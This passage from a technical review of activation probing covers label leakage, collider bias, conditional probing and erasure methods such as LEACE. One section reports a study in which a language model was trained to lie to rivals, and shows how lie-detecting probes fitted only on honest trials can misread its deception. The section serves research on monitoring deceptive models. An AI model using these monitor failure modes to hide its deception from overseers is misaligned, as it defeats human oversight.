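Reweighting reduces precision roughly as much as losing a quarter of the examples would. Discarding examples until the four combinations are equally common would remove half of them. Rao and colleagues similarly objected that matching wastes data.

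Under AND, the sample contains no photographs with tails on the left and the label yes, so calculating the weight for this combination would require dividing by zero. No other set of weights can remove the correlation either. Two yes/no variables are uncorrelated only if they are independent, so tails on the left would have to be as common among the yes photographs as among the no photographs. Weights can achieve this only by dropping the yes photographs, which is within-class decoding again, or by dropping every photograph with tails on the left, which leaves nothing to decode.

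Rao and colleagues tested their weights on predicting age and a cognitive impairment score from brain scans. Using the weights was no more accurate than ignoring the confound, and giving the model the confound as an extra input made predictions less accurate. They measured accuracy on new people from a population without the confounding, whereas the aim of a probing study is to find out what information is present. Their result is still a reason to fit and score a probe on the same mix of examples, particularly if the label is one of the probe's inputs.

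### Giving the label to the probe

*Conditional probing*, the method that measures what activations add to a baseline, can be used with the label as that baseline. John Hewitt and three colleagues at Stanford designed it to correct a flaw in the usual comparison, which subtracts a baseline's score from the score of the activations alone:

Perf(h) − Perf(B),

where Perf is a probe's performance and B is the baseline. If the activations contain only what the baseline lacks, this difference can be small or even negative. Conditional probing gives the baseline to both probes:

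Perf([B; h]) − Perf([B; 0]).

The activations then get credit for whatever they add, and lose nothing for failing to repeat what is already in the baseline.

The difference estimates what Hewitt and colleagues call conditional V-information, where V is a family of probes, such as all linear ones. They first define the uncertainty that remains for the best probe in the family. For a component A with the label as baseline, this is

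H_V(A | Y, h) = the lowest average of −log₂ p(A) that any probe in V can reach,

where p(A) is the probability that the probe gives to the true value of A, and the probe receives both Y and h. The usable information that the activations add to the label is then

I_V(h → A | Y) = H_V(A | Y) − H_V(A | Y, h).

If V contains every possible function, this quantity is ordinary conditional mutual information. If V is more limited, the quantity includes only information that the chosen kind of probe can read, so a network can increase it through computation, such as decrypting a message.

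The chain rule carries over to usable information. It follows from their definitions that

I_V(h → A) = I_V(Y → A) + I_V(h → A | Y) − I_V(Y → A | h).

For a linear probe, the last term is zero if some weighted sum of the activations equals the label exactly. If the sum is only above a threshold for yes and below it for no, being given the label may still help, because the probe can't turn the sum into a yes or no by itself.

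Hewitt and colleagues tested conditional probing on language models. They measured how much information later layers added to the word embedding, a vector that depends on the word but not its sentence. By the usual comparison, ELMo's first layer added 0.20 bits about a word's part of speech and its second layer added 0.16. With conditional probing, the figures were 0.22 and 0.20. The second layer still added less, but half of the original gap came from its having lost information about the word itself.

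The usual comparison showed part-of-speech information fading in the later of RoBERTa's twelve layers. Conditional probing showed that only the part already available from the word embedding faded, while the part that depends on context lasted into deeper layers. Conditional probing did not change the results for named entities and sentiment. For sentiment in ELMo's first layer, the conditional estimate was slightly lower than the ordinary difference (0.17 against 0.18 bits). By definition it cannot be lower, so differences of 0.01 bits in these results are within the error of the estimates.

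With the label as the baseline, only the second probe needs fitting. Hewitt and colleagues had to fit a first probe to measure how much information the word embedding provided. With a yes/no label, H_V(A | Y) is the ordinary H(A | Y), which the researcher can calculate from the counts. For the coins, it is 0.689 bits.

For AND, the result then agrees with within-class decoding. All yes photographs show heads on the left, so a very large weight on the label lets the probe classify them correctly whatever the activations are. Its other weights are then free to fit the no photographs. The improvement in bits is three quarters of what a probe fitted only on the no photographs would achieve, because they make up three quarters of the set. Probes are usually fitted with a penalty on large weights, which can make the two results disagree.

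For labels with support in both classes, a linear conditional probe uses the same weights on the activations in each class and changes only the offset. It misses relationships that reverse between classes, like the one in the XOR example. Separate within-class probes can find them, but each has fewer examples to learn from. (A researcher can also remove the offset by subtracting each class's average activations before probing, which has problems of its own.)

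The definitions allow several baselines at once, so a researcher could supply both the label and the activations of an untrained copy of the network. The probe would then measure what training made easier to decode, rather than what the layer merely passed on from the photograph.

### When two variables coincide

All these methods need examples in which the component and the label differ. If every photograph in the probing set shows heads on the right, the label "A and B" always equals A. The researcher would then fit the left-coin probe and the label probe to identical data and get the same probe twice. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, calls this complete agreement perfect aliasing and shows how it can mislead people who use probes to detect lying.

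Jayabahu gave language models a secret bit and a game in which they should report the bit truthfully to an ally and report its opposite to a rival. A researcher might fit a "truth probe" on conversations with allies, where the model is honest, and then use it to monitor conversations with rivals. But with allies, the true bit and the answer the game prescribes are always the same, so the researcher can't tell from those conversations which of them the probe tracks. With rivals, the two are always opposite, so a probe with an AUC of a for the truth on rival trials must have an AUC of 1 − a for the prescribed answer.

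Jayabahu used reinforcement learning to train Gemma-2-9B to play the game, and the model lied on every rival trial in the evaluation. A linear probe could still read the true bit from the final layer. Probes fitted on ally and rival trials together had an AUC of 1.000 for the truth on held-out rival trials. Probes fitted only on ally trials averaged 0.006 on the same activations across three training runs, which could easily be mistaken for a sign that the model had stopped representing the truth.

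The second set of probes had about twice as many training examples, and Jayabahu did not run a comparison with equal numbers. The result therefore shows that the information was present, but not how much of the improvement came from separating the two variables. The prompt also stated the bit, so the probes may have been reading a copy of the input. In another version, Gemma had to work the bit out by comparing two quantities. The probe then stayed at chance through layer 16 and later reached 1.000, whereas the stated bit was readable by layer 4. This makes simple copying less likely in the second version, but none of the models Jayabahu tested on that version lied reliably.

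Testing on more data of the same kind does not expose the problem. For one prompt given to Llama-3.1-8B, two probes classified every held-out ally trial correctly, but their AUCs for the truth on rival trials were 0.080 and 0.986. Aliasing does not always lead to the wrong reading, however. Two models gave rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, and probes fitted on their ally trials had AUCs of 0.815 and 0.969 for the truth.

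The game has the same structure as an XOR label. The true bit and the prescribed answer correspond to the two coins, and whether they differ depends on who is asking. Under XOR, the left coin always matches the right one in the no class and always opposes it in the yes class, so a probe fitted inside one class can't distinguish the two coins. For an XOR of fair coins, the researcher should therefore fit one probe on both classes, as Jayabahu did with allies and rivals, instead of decoding within a class. This has no drawback, because the label alone doesn't help predict either coin. A linear probe fitted on both classes also can't decode the left coin by combining separate readings of the right coin and the label.

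In the set where the right coin always shows heads, the researcher has to add photographs with tails on the right. These separate the left coin from the label, but only inside the no class, because under AND every photograph in the yes class has heads on the left.

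## Why a component can be decodable within a class without being encoded

Within-class decoding removes the information that the label carries about the left coin, but it also introduces a dependence between the two coins. They are independent across all the photographs, but among those labeled no, if the right coin shows heads, the left one must show tails, because two heads would have made the label yes. A decoder can therefore predict the left coin above chance from a layer that encodes only the label and the right coin. It can also do so from a layer that encodes only the network's output, if that output is lower for two tails than for one.

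### Fixing the label makes independent components dependent

Statisticians call a variable that depends on two others a collider, because two arrows meet at it in a causal diagram. Holding a collider fixed generally makes its causes dependent. Epidemiologists call this Berkson's paradox, and AI researchers call it explaining away. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016), in *Causal Inference in Statistics*, trace work on colliders back to the economist Pigou in 1911. In one of Berkson's examples, recounted by Nguyen, Dafoe and Ogburn in *The Magnitude and Direction of Collider Bias for Binary Variables* (2016), diabetes and inflammation of the gallbladder can each put a person in hospital, so the two conditions may be associated among hospital patients even if they are independent in the general population.

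Pearl and colleagues work through a case that is almost the same as the AND label. Someone tosses two fair coins, and a bell rings if at least one lands heads. If the bell rings, the first coin shows heads with probability 2/3. Learning that the second coin shows heads lowers this to 1/2, because the second coin alone is enough to make the bell ring. If heads means that a component is false and tails that it is true, the bell rings exactly when the AND label is no.

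Now suppose a layer holds two numbers, the label and the right coin, and a researcher probes it for the left coin among the no photographs. Heads on the left always comes with tails on the right. Of the photographs with tails on the left, half have heads on the right, and the probe correctly ranks these lower. The other half look the same to the probe as those with heads on the left, so they count as ties. The AUC is 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 0.75. The right coin also reduces the uncertainty about the left coin from 0.918 to 0.667 bits, a gain of about 0.25 bits. (Accuracy stays at 67%, because guessing tails every time is still as good as any other rule.)

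Averaged over both classes, the gain is 0.189 bits. Under the chain rule, all of this gain counts as surviving signal, and it equals 27% of the 0.689 bits that a layer encoding both coins would have.

Nguyen and colleagues derived the exact size of the effect for two independent binary causes. In the notation used here, the covariance of A and B among examples with label y is

cov(A, B | Y = y) = [P(A=1) P(A=0) P(B=1) P(B=0) / P(Y=y)²] × (q₀₀q₁₁ − q₁₀q₀₁),

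where q₁₀ is the probability of label y when A = 1 and B = 0, and so on. For the no class under AND, q₁₁ is 0 and the other three are 1, so the covariance is (1/16)/(9/16) × (−1) = −1/9. That is a correlation of −0.5. They also proved that if each cause makes the effect more likely whatever the value of the other, the causes are negatively related in at least one of the two classes. The majority of three meets this condition, and any two of its bits have a correlation of −1/3 in both classes.

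Under XOR, the same formula gives a covariance of 1/4 in the no class and −1/4 in the yes class, or correlations of 1 and −1, so the layer holding the label and the right coin gave perfect within-class scores for the left coin. *Some new insights into information decomposition in complex systems* (2015) gives the same result in bits, with the two inputs of an XOR sharing 0 bits, but 1 bit once the output is known. Pearl and colleagues call such cases "pathological" because the output is unrelated to each input only if the probabilities are exactly even, and they advise readers to ignore these cases in practice. But a researcher who chooses XOR with fair bits to get a label floor of zero creates such a case on purpose. This choice removes the leak through the label but makes the dependence within each class as strong as possible.

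Uneven coins can make the AND case much worse. The AUC for the left coin, from a layer that holds only the label and the right coin, is

AUC = (1 + P(B = 1)) / 2.

If the right coin lands heads 90% of the time, the AUC is 0.95. With more than two components, P(B = 1) is replaced by the probability that all the other conditions are met. For an AND of k fair bits, the AUC is 1/2 + 1/2^k, the same as the label floor, so both problems shrink at the same rate as conditions are added. If the other conditions are nearly always all met, the AUC stays high regardless of how many there are.

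Holding the label fixed in a different way does not help. *Biased Exposure–Health Effect Estimates from Selection in Cohort Studies* lists restriction, stratification and regression adjustment as ways of conditioning on a variable, and all of them create the dependence. In probing, these correspond respectively to decoding in one class, decoding in each class, and giving the label to the probe. Reweighting has a similar effect. In the majority of three, the weights that make A unrelated to the label also make A differ from B in two thirds of the weighted examples.

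Holding the network's answer fixed, rather than the true label, may weaken the dependence if the network makes mistakes. Pearl and colleagues add a witness who always reports ringing when the bell rings, but also reports it half of the time when the bell is silent. After a report of ringing, the probability that the first coin is heads is 0.571, and learning that the second coin is heads lowers it to 0.5. The correlation between the coins weakens from −0.5 to about −0.17.

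### The network's output is graded

The second problem arises even if the layer encodes nothing except the network's output. A network does not usually compute its answer as a plain 0 or 1. It computes a logit, a number with no upper or lower limit, and the function σ turns this into a probability. Suppose the logit is

z = 10 × (A + B − 1.5).

Two heads give a logit of 5, one head gives −5, and two tails give −15, so the probabilities of yes are 0.993, 0.007 and 0.0000003. The network classifies every photograph correctly, and training on the label does not bring the last two logits together.

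This logit tracks the number of conditions met. Among the photographs labeled "no", all those with heads on the left have a logit of −5, while those with tails on the left are split evenly between −15 and −5. The AUC for the left coin is again 0.75, and the gain is again about 0.25 bits. Over the whole probing set, the logit carries 0.5 bits about the left coin and has an AUC of 0.875, compared with 0.311 bits and 0.75 for the label.

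A linear probe can always read the logit from the last hidden layer, because the network computes the logit as a weighted sum of that layer's activations.

The score can also be very unstable. If the network weights the left coin slightly more, with z = 12A + 10B − 16, the logits in the no class are −4 for heads on the left only, −6 for heads on the right only, and −16 for two tails. The AUC is now 1 for the left coin and 0.5 for the right coin. Swapping the two weights swaps the scores, so two training runs of the same design could give opposite impressions of which coin the network represents, even though each layer holds a single number and both networks depend on both coins.

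### Conditioning on more than the label

The usual remedy for dependence between causes is to hold one of them fixed as well. *Target Trial Emulation and Bias Through Missing Eligibility Data*, which studies a drug for preventing respiratory illness in infants, describes an association between two variables that arises when researchers keep only cases with complete records, and recommends conditioning on either variable to remove it. To test for the left coin, this means using only photographs labeled "no" with tails on the right. A layer that holds only the label and the right coin has identical activations for all these photographs, so the AUC drops to 0.5.

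With many components, splitting the examples this way soon leaves too few in each group. With seven binary components, for example, the other six already have 64 combinations. The researcher can instead use the label and the other components as the baseline inputs, following the method in *Conditional probing*. The baseline probe must be flexible enough to use them. Under XOR, the label and the right coin determine the left coin, but a linear probe can't compute it from them. If the layer contains the product of the label and the right coin, adding the activations raises the score from chance to perfect, even though they contain no information beyond what the baseline already had.

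The same product explains why separate linear probes for each class form a richer family than one pooled linear probe. Fitting a separate probe in each class is equivalent to fitting one probe of the form

w · h + b + Y(v · h + c),

which can use the label multiplied by each activation. Under XOR, A = B + Y − 2BY, so the product BY is all that a linear probe on B and Y was missing, and splitting the examples supplies it. The probing method then does part of the computation that the researcher may attribute to the network. The single linear probe in *Conditional probing* avoids this, and Hewitt and colleagues treat the choice of family as a hypothesis about how the information is encoded. A pooled probe is no protection under AND or majority, though. AND has only one class in which the component varies, and in the majority of three the dependence has the same sign in both classes.

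For leakage through a graded output, the remedy is to condition on the logit z instead of the binary label. The researcher can group examples with similar logits, or use the logit as the baseline. This also simplifies the accounting. The earlier split into leakage and surviving signal was exact only if the activations determined the label, but they always determine the logit at any layer through which all of the network's computation passes. So

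I(A; h) = I(A; z) + I(A; h | z)

needs no correction. A layer that encodes only the number of heads has 0.5 bits of leakage and no surviving signal. One that encodes both coins has 0.5 bits of each.

The two remedies interfere with each other, because the logit is a collider too. In an example from Pearl and colleagues, Z = X + Y, so anyone who knows that Z is 10 and X is 3 also knows that Y is 7. If the logit tracks the number of heads and the researcher keeps only photographs with exactly one, the left coin is always the opposite of the right coin. A layer that encodes the right coin as well as the logit then predicts the left coin perfectly. If the researcher instead holds the right coin fixed at tails, the number of heads is 1 when the left coin is heads and 0 when it is tails, so a layer that encodes only the number of heads predicts the left coin with an AUC of 1. Holding both fixed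 leaves no variation in the left coin.

Information-theoretic methods for identifying information that appears only in combination do not solve the problem here. Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, divide the information that two sources give about a target into unique information, redundant information that both sources provide, and synergy, which comes only from the combination. If the sources are the label and the right coin, the 0.189 bits that the right coin adds are entirely synergy, since the right coin alone provides no information about the left one. But if the second source is a layer that holds both the right coin and the label, the same 0.189 bits count as unique to that layer. *Some new insights into information decomposition in complex systems* describes a measure by Maurer and Wolf, which is the lowest conditional information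 that can be reached by replacing the label with a degraded version of it. For any layer that carries the label, no degraded version gives a lower value than the label itself, so the result is still 0.189 bits.

### What the strictest test can measure

Holding the label and all the other components fixed has a cost, which follows directly from the definition of the label. Let B now stand for all the other components together, and consider the examples with B = b and Y = y. If two values of A, a and a′, both occur among them, then

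f(a, b) = y = f(a′, b).

Replacing a with a′ would not change the label, so a probe fitted on these examples can measure only a distinction that the task does not require for them.

If flipping a binary component A changes the label, then b and y determine A, and these examples fail the support condition. With b and y fixed, A can vary only in examples where flipping it does not change the label. Under AND, for example, when the right coin is heads, the label equals the left coin, so the left coin is constant once the label is fixed. When the right coin is tails, the label is no whatever the left coin shows, so only these examples are usable.

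For fair, independent bits, the most information about A that can survive, in bits, equals the probability that flipping A leaves the label unchanged.

| Label | Most that can survive with the label fixed | Part that the other components can supply | Most that can survive with the other components fixed too |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND of two | 0.689 | 0.189 | 0.5 |
| AND of three | 0.862 | 0.112 | 0.75 |
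| Majority of three | 0.811 | 0.311 | 0.5 |
| XOR of two | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The more often a component decides the label, the less the strictest test can detect. Under XOR, each coin always affects the label, so the test cannot be run.

A layer can score zero on the strictest test and still carry information about the left coin, as the layer that holds the right coin and the label does. A programmer might evaluate "A and B" by checking the right coin first, answering no if it shows tails, and checking the left coin only if it shows heads. The right coin and the answer together record every result of this procedure, and they reveal what the left coin shows whenever it affects the label. The layer still scores zero because the strictest test uses only photographs in which the program never had to check the left coin. The layer's score of 0.75 in ordinary within-class decoding partly reflects real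 information, since the label distinguishes heads from tails on the left when the right coin shows heads. However, the layer has no separate variable for the left coin.

The proof also works with the logit in place of the label. When the logit and all the other components are fixed, the remaining differences in A have no effect on the network's output, including its confidence.

Networks often keep information that their task does not require. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks on MultiNLI much as Kumar and colleagues did, but kept tense constant instead of negation. They used only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, then probed the networks for tense on sentences in both tenses, where chance accuracy was 50%. One recurrent network scored 82.8%, compared with 82.9% for the same design trained on an equal number of ordinary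 pairs.

Much of this information came from word embeddings pretrained on other text. In networks trained on all of MultiNLI, replacing those embeddings with random starting values reduced the same design's score for tense from 82.5% to 61.4%. Ravichander and colleagues also ran synthetic experiments in which the property varied randomly with respect to the task, and networks still encoded it well above chance. That is closer to the case of the left coin when the right one shows tails. A positive result on the strictest test may therefore reflect information that came from pretraining or that training didn't remove, even if the task never required the distinction.

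### Does a count encode its components?

A layer that holds the number of heads passes the strictest test with an AUC of 1, but fails completely when the researcher conditions on the logit. Which result to believe depends on what we mean by "encoding the left coin".

One argument that the count encodes the left coin is that turning the coin over always changes the count, even in photographs where the label stays the same. A network that checks each condition and adds up the results would produce the same pattern. The argument is stronger if the conditions are unlike each other. If the label is "red and round", it is hard to see how a network could count the conditions met without evaluating both colour and shape.

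Arguably, the layer doesn't encode the left coin, because the count alone doesn't determine whether that coin landed heads. Heads on the left only and heads on the right only produce the same activations, so the layer doesn't preserve which coin landed heads. If the two coins are similar, the network might not have processed them separately. It could, for example, have derived the count from the total area covered by portraits.

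The second answer better fits the question the probe is meant to settle, which is whether the activations distinguish photographs by the left coin. The count is still evidence that the network's output responds to that coin. A layer holding only the binary label would not show this response for photographs with tails on the right.

Comparing the three kinds of "no" photograph in pairs gives more information than running only one of these tests. Each entry below shows whether a probe could tell the two kinds apart.

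| Layer encodes the label and | Heads on left only vs two tails | Heads on left only vs heads on right only | Heads on right only vs two tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing else | no | no | no |
| the right coin | no | yes | yes |
| the number of heads | yes | no | yes |
| the left coin | yes | yes | no |
| both coins | yes | yes | yes |

If two tails and heads on the right only are equally common, the within-class AUC of a probe for the left coin is the average of its AUCs for separating heads on the left only from each of those two outcomes. The right coin gives 0.5 against two tails and 1 against heads on the right only, while the number of heads gives 1 and 0.5, so both average 0.75. A probe with a within-class AUC above 0.75 must exceed 0.5 in both comparisons, so neither the right coin alone nor an exact count can explain its score. A logit with unequal weights still can, such as 12A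 + 10B − 16, where A and B are 1 if the left and right coins land heads and 0 otherwise. The researcher therefore also needs to check how well the logit alone predicts the left coin.

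## Regressing the label out before decoding

Splitting the probing set by label leaves each probe with fewer examples, and is awkward with a continuous label. Label-residualised decoding keeps all the examples in one set. The researcher estimates the part of the data that the label predicts, subtracts it, and probes the remainder. Brain-imaging researchers use the same method to remove the effects of nuisance variables such as age, and call it confound regression.

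### With a yes/no label, regression subtracts class means

A regression on a yes/no label has only two values of Y to fit, so its line passes exactly through the average of each class. For one activation h, it predicts

ĥ = m_no + (m_yes − m_no) × Y,

where m_no and m_yes are the averages of h over the examples with each label. Subtracting this prediction therefore means subtracting the average of the example's own class.

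Regressing the label out of the component also subtracts the component's average within each label class. In the coin example, A is 1 for heads and 0 for tails, so its average is the share of heads, which is 1 among the yes photographs and 1/3 among the no photographs. After the subtraction, the component is 0 for every yes photograph, 2/3 for a no photograph with heads on the left, and −1/3 for a no photograph with tails on the left.

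The variance of A is 1/4. The part that the label explains is the variance of the class averages around the overall average of 1/2:

1/4 × (1 − 1/2)² + 3/4 × (1/3 − 1/2)² = 1/12.

So the label explains one third of A's variance, and two thirds remain.

| Label | Share of A's variance explained by the label | Share left |
|---|---|---|
| AND of two | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| AND of three | 1/7 | 6/7 |
| Majority of three | 1/4 | 3/4 |
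| XOR of two | 0 | 1 |

These shares depend on the probing set, as the label floor does. When half the photographs show two heads, the AND label explains half the variance instead of a third.

A linear probe relies on the covariance between activations and component, which splits in a similar way. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, a study of private attributes in shared medical-image data, derive the formula

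Cov(h, A) = average covariance inside the classes + P(yes) P(no) (m_yes − m_no)(a_yes − a_no),

where a_yes and a_no are the class averages of A. The last term is the linear form of label leakage. With the coins, it equals 1/8 of the distance between the two class averages of h, whether or not h has anything else to do with the left coin. Subtracting class means from either h or A removes this term and leaves the covariance inside the classes as it was.

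### Subtracting from the activations, the component, or both

The choice still matters, because a probe's score depends on variances as well as covariances. The table compares two layers under the AND label, one that holds only the label and one that holds a single number, A + 2Y, which determines the left coin exactly. The scores are R², the share of the target's variance that a linear probe predicts.

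| Class means subtracted from | Layer holding Y | Layer holding A + 2Y |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| the activations | 0 | 0.67 |
| the component | 0 | 0.11 |
| both | 0 | 1 |

If the researcher regresses the label out of the activations but not out of A, the remaining activations are uncorrelated with the part of A that the label explains. That part is a third of A's variance, so R² can't exceed 2/3, however well the layer encodes the coin. AUC has no such ceiling here, because every photograph with heads on the left still gets a higher value than every photograph with tails there.

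If the researcher regresses the label out of the component but not out of the activations, the activations still vary with the label, and this variation acts as noise that lowers R² to 0.11. R² would be higher in a layer with a separate copy of the label, because the probe could use the copy to cancel the noise.

Subtracting the label's contribution from both the activations and A gives the partial correlation, which is the usual choice for a linear probe. By the Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem, the probe's weights are the same as those from predicting A from the activations and the label together. The method is therefore conditional probing with squared error instead of bits. It has the same weaknesses when relationships reverse between classes and when components become dependent once the label is fixed.

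### Erasing the label's direction with LEACE

Class-mean subtraction needs the label of every example. *LEACE* (2023) describes a single fixed transformation that removes the label from all the examples without looking up their labels.

The paper proves that linear predictors can't beat a constant guess at the label if and only if every class has the same average activations. The proof that equal averages are sufficient is short. Under a convex loss, such as the log loss that most probes minimise, replacing a linear probe's outputs in a class with their average never raises the expected loss. The probe's loss is therefore at least what it would be if every example sat at its class average. If the averages are all equal, the probe would then give every example the same output, which is a constant guess.

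The transformation is

r(h) = h − W⁺ P W (h − m),

where m is the overall average. W rescales the activations so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance, P picks out the direction that varies with the label, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. Of all the fixed linear transformations (with an offset) that equalise the class averages, this one changes the activations least in mean squared distance. If the correction may depend on each example's label, the smallest change is the regression residual plus a constant, which for a yes/no label is class-mean subtraction again.

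For a binary label, LEACE deletes one direction, which can remove more of the component than subtracting class means does. Suppose a layer holds the two coins as separate numbers, A and B. The best linear prediction of the AND label weights them equally, so LEACE removes their sum and leaves their difference, A − B. This difference predicts half of A's variance, compared with two thirds after class-mean subtraction. If the layer held only the left coin, LEACE would erase it completely. A probe that performs at chance after LEACE is therefore poor evidence that the component was absent.

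LEACE, however, can handle a graded output. If a layer holds only the number of heads, class-mean subtraction leaves the difference between one head and no heads, so the within-class AUC stays at 0.75. LEACE removes that difference too. This works only if the output lies along the direction that best predicts the label, which may be only roughly true in a real network.

Information erased at one layer may become decodable again at a later one. In *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model*, Zhang, Bietti and colleagues (2026) erased information about how spread out a galaxy is and could decode it again one layer later. This doesn't affect a probe on the edited layer, but a researcher who runs the rest of the network on edited activations may have to erase at every layer in turn, as *LEACE* proposes.

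Some researchers will want to erase the component instead, to test whether the network uses it. Because A and Y are correlated, erasing A from the whole probing set also damages the label. He and colleagues prove that if the label is still linearly readable after any such erasure, some covariance with A must remain inside at least one label class. Their alternative, TC-LEACE, removes only the covariance inside the classes. They tested it on chest X-rays, with a collapsed lung as the label and the presence of a chest tube as the attribute. It recovered most of the label accuracy that LEACE had lost, and tubes were about as hard to detect within the classes as after LEACE.

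The X-rays are also a real example of how a comparison with the label floor can miss a surviving signal. After LEACE, an attacker using the images' activations did worse at detecting tubes than someone who knew only the diagnosis, but could still detect them among patients with the same diagnosis.

### What a nonlinear probe can still read

Making the class means equal prevents only linear probes from using the label. Suppose an activation depends on the coins only through the label. It is 0 for every no photograph and either 8 or 12, at random, for a yes photograph. Subtracting the class means of 0 and 10 leaves 0 for no and −2 or 2 for yes. A linear probe for the left coin now has an AUC of 0.5. But a small neural network can learn that any value far from 0 means yes, and therefore that the left coin is heads, which brings the AUC back to 0.75, its value before the subtraction.

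Even a linear probe can sometimes recover the label after the subtraction. *Representation of color, form, and their conjunction*, a brain-imaging study, warns that a linear classifier can tell apart two conditions with identical average patterns if their noise differs. Suppose that, after the subtraction, an activation is 1 for 90% of yes photographs, −9 for the other 10%, and 0 for every no photograph. Both labels average 0, but a threshold at 0.5 classifies every no photograph and 90% of the yes photographs correctly. This doesn't contradict the LEACE proof, which covers convex losses, because accuracy is not a convex loss. A probe fitted to convergence with log loss would give this activation no weight, but one fitted another way might use it.

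The obvious check is to probe the adjusted activations for the label, using the same kind of probe, linear or nonlinear, as for the component. He and colleagues point out that a linear probe scored on the data used to fit LEACE is at chance by construction, so the check has to use held-out examples.

A researcher who wants a nonlinear probe can avoid much of this by subtracting class means from the component. The adjusted component averages zero in each class, so no function of the label can predict it better than a constant in squared error. But the researcher has to keep the adjusted values as numbers. Under AND, sorting them into "negative" and "zero or more" recovers the original tails and heads, which restores the leak.

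### Removal that adds a leak

Subtracting class means can even make the label easier to read. Suppose a unit is either on (1) or off (0). It is on for 60% of yes photographs and 40% of no photographs, and the coins have no other effect on it. Guessing the left coin from this unit gives the right answer 55% of the time. After the subtraction, the unit's value is 0.4 or −0.6 for yes photographs and 0.6 or −0.4 for no photographs. Each value occurs in only one class, so a nonlinear probe can read the label without error and guess the left coin correctly 75% of the time.

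Subtracting class means can leak the label even if the unit originally carried no information about it, because the two means nearly always differ slightly in a finite sample, and a slight difference is enough to mark each example with its class. Many networks use units that output exactly 0 for a large share of inputs, and the subtraction splits those zeros into two values, one for each class.

In *Confound-leakage*, Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2023) gave that name to leakage caused by removing confounds. A possible case appears in *Pitfalls in using ML to predict cognitive function performance*, which used speech features to predict scores on a cognitive test. Sex, age and education correlated strongly with the scores, yet removing them slightly improved the predictions. The authors concluded that the removal had leaked information about these variables, which they thought more likely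 because they used many features.

That inference is reasonable but not certain. Regressing the label out can also improve a prediction without any leakage, by removing noise, as it did for the layer that holds A + 2Y. Shuffling the component within each label class and repeating the whole procedure would help distinguish the two explanations, because a leaked label also raises the shuffled scores.

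### Where to fit the class means

The researcher should compute the class means from the training examples in each cross-validation fold and subtract those same means from the held-out examples. Computing the means from all the examples at once can push scores below chance.

To see why, suppose the activations are pure noise. If the researcher uses class means from the whole set, the deviations in the yes class add up to zero. When a held-out yes photograph lies above its class mean, the remaining yes photographs must lie slightly below it on average. They all show heads on the left, so the probe learns to associate heads with slightly lower values and is biased towards tails for the held-out photograph. Among the no photographs the effect is weaker. It makes the probe more accurate on those with heads but less accurate on those with tails, which are twice as common. The bias from one activation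 is tiny, but it has the same sign in every activation, so it can become large in a layer with thousands of them.

Fitting the regression inside each cross-validation fold is now an established version of the method. *Automatic and Fast Encoding of Representational Uncertainty* used this approach on magnetic recordings of brain activity. For each sensor and moment, a regression predicted the signal from eight properties of the image, including its average brightness and colour, and the decoder received the residuals. Leakage errors of this general kind are common. In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) counted 294 papers known to be affected, across 17 fields.

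The probe should also be fitted on the same examples used to compute the means. The subtraction is never exact on new data. For LEACE, He and colleagues show that the squared difference remaining between the class means grows with the number of activations divided by the number of examples. A probe fitted on a second set of examples could learn to use that difference.

### Pooling unequal classes

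Scoring can introduce another error. Neuroscientists often convert each response to a z-score, its distance in standard deviations from the mean of its experimental condition, and then pool the conditions. If heads are more common in one class, the class means differ partly because of the component itself, so subtracting them removes some of the signal.

In the majority of three, A is 1 in three quarters of the yes class and one quarter of the no class. Suppose a layer holds A plus enough random noise to make the AUC inside each class 0.90. Subtracting each class's mean halves the average gap between examples with A = 1 in the yes class and examples with A = 0 in the no class. These make up 9/16 of all pairs, and their AUC falls to 0.74. For the opposite pairs, with A = 1 in the no class and A = 0 in the yes class, the AUC rises to 0.97, but they make up only 1/16 of the total. The pooled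 AUC is 0.81. Dividing by each class's standard deviation doesn't help, because the two classes have the same spread.

These figures follow from a formula that He and colleagues derived for the accuracy lost through erasure. They tested it on 85 pairs of attributes in photographs of faces, and the predicted losses tracked the measured ones. A probing study can easily remedy this by counting only pairs of examples with the same label, as in the combined AUC for within-class decoding.

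### Dividing a layer's variance among concepts

All of these methods measure how well the activations predict the component. *ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) instead measures how much of a layer's variance each concept explains, given the other concepts and the label.

ICON first uses partial least squares, which looks for a weighted mix of the activations and a weighted mix of the concepts that have the largest possible covariance. The label is one of the concepts. The procedure subtracts that pair of mixes, looks for the next, and stops when a new pair adds less than 1% of the total squared covariance. Within each pair, ICON ranks the concepts by their squared weights and adds them to a regression one at a time. Each concept gets credit only for the variance it explains beyond the concepts ranked above it. The shares then satisfy

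Σ_k importance(k) + unexplained share = 1.

The unexplained share includes concepts missing from the list and anything the layer encodes nonlinearly. Because the shares always add up to one, researchers can compare them across layers.

Rane and colleagues trained 90 small networks on simulated images for which they knew each concept's true importance. Of 100 available concepts, only 15 affected the images. The other 85 had a true importance of zero, though 60 of them correlated with concepts that did affect the images. For the 15, true importance was the share of a layer's variance that came from changing the concept in the simulation. Each method received 30 concepts and 500 images, and its error could range from 0 (exact) to 1.

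In the two hidden layers tested, ICON's errors were 0.34 and 0.22, compared with 0.52 and 0.39 for the best of seven alternatives. On the network's single output number, an ordinary regression measure did slightly better than ICON (0.14 against 0.15). As the correlation of the irrelevant concepts rose from 0 to 0.6, the importance that linear probes assigned them grew by a factor of 8 to 12, compared with at most 1.2 for ICON. This comparison is a little unfair to probes because their scores are not shares of variance. An error of 0.22 still means that about a fifth of the importance is misassigned.

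The most relevant test used a network trained to classify photographs of skin lesions. Rane and colleagues pasted the dark rim of a microscope lens into some of the melanoma images used for probing. The network had never seen this artifact in training, so they took its true importance in the last two layers to be zero. They then varied the artifact's correlation with the melanoma label from 0.30 to 0.94 by changing how many melanoma images contained it.

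With ICON, the artifact's share of the total score over all concepts stayed below 1% at every correlation. With the linear probe, its share rose with the correlation and reached 12%. Only the probing set changed, not the network, as in Kumar and colleagues' experiments on clean networks. The artifact also became more common as its correlation rose, which may have made it easier for the probe to learn, so label leakage may not account for the whole increase.

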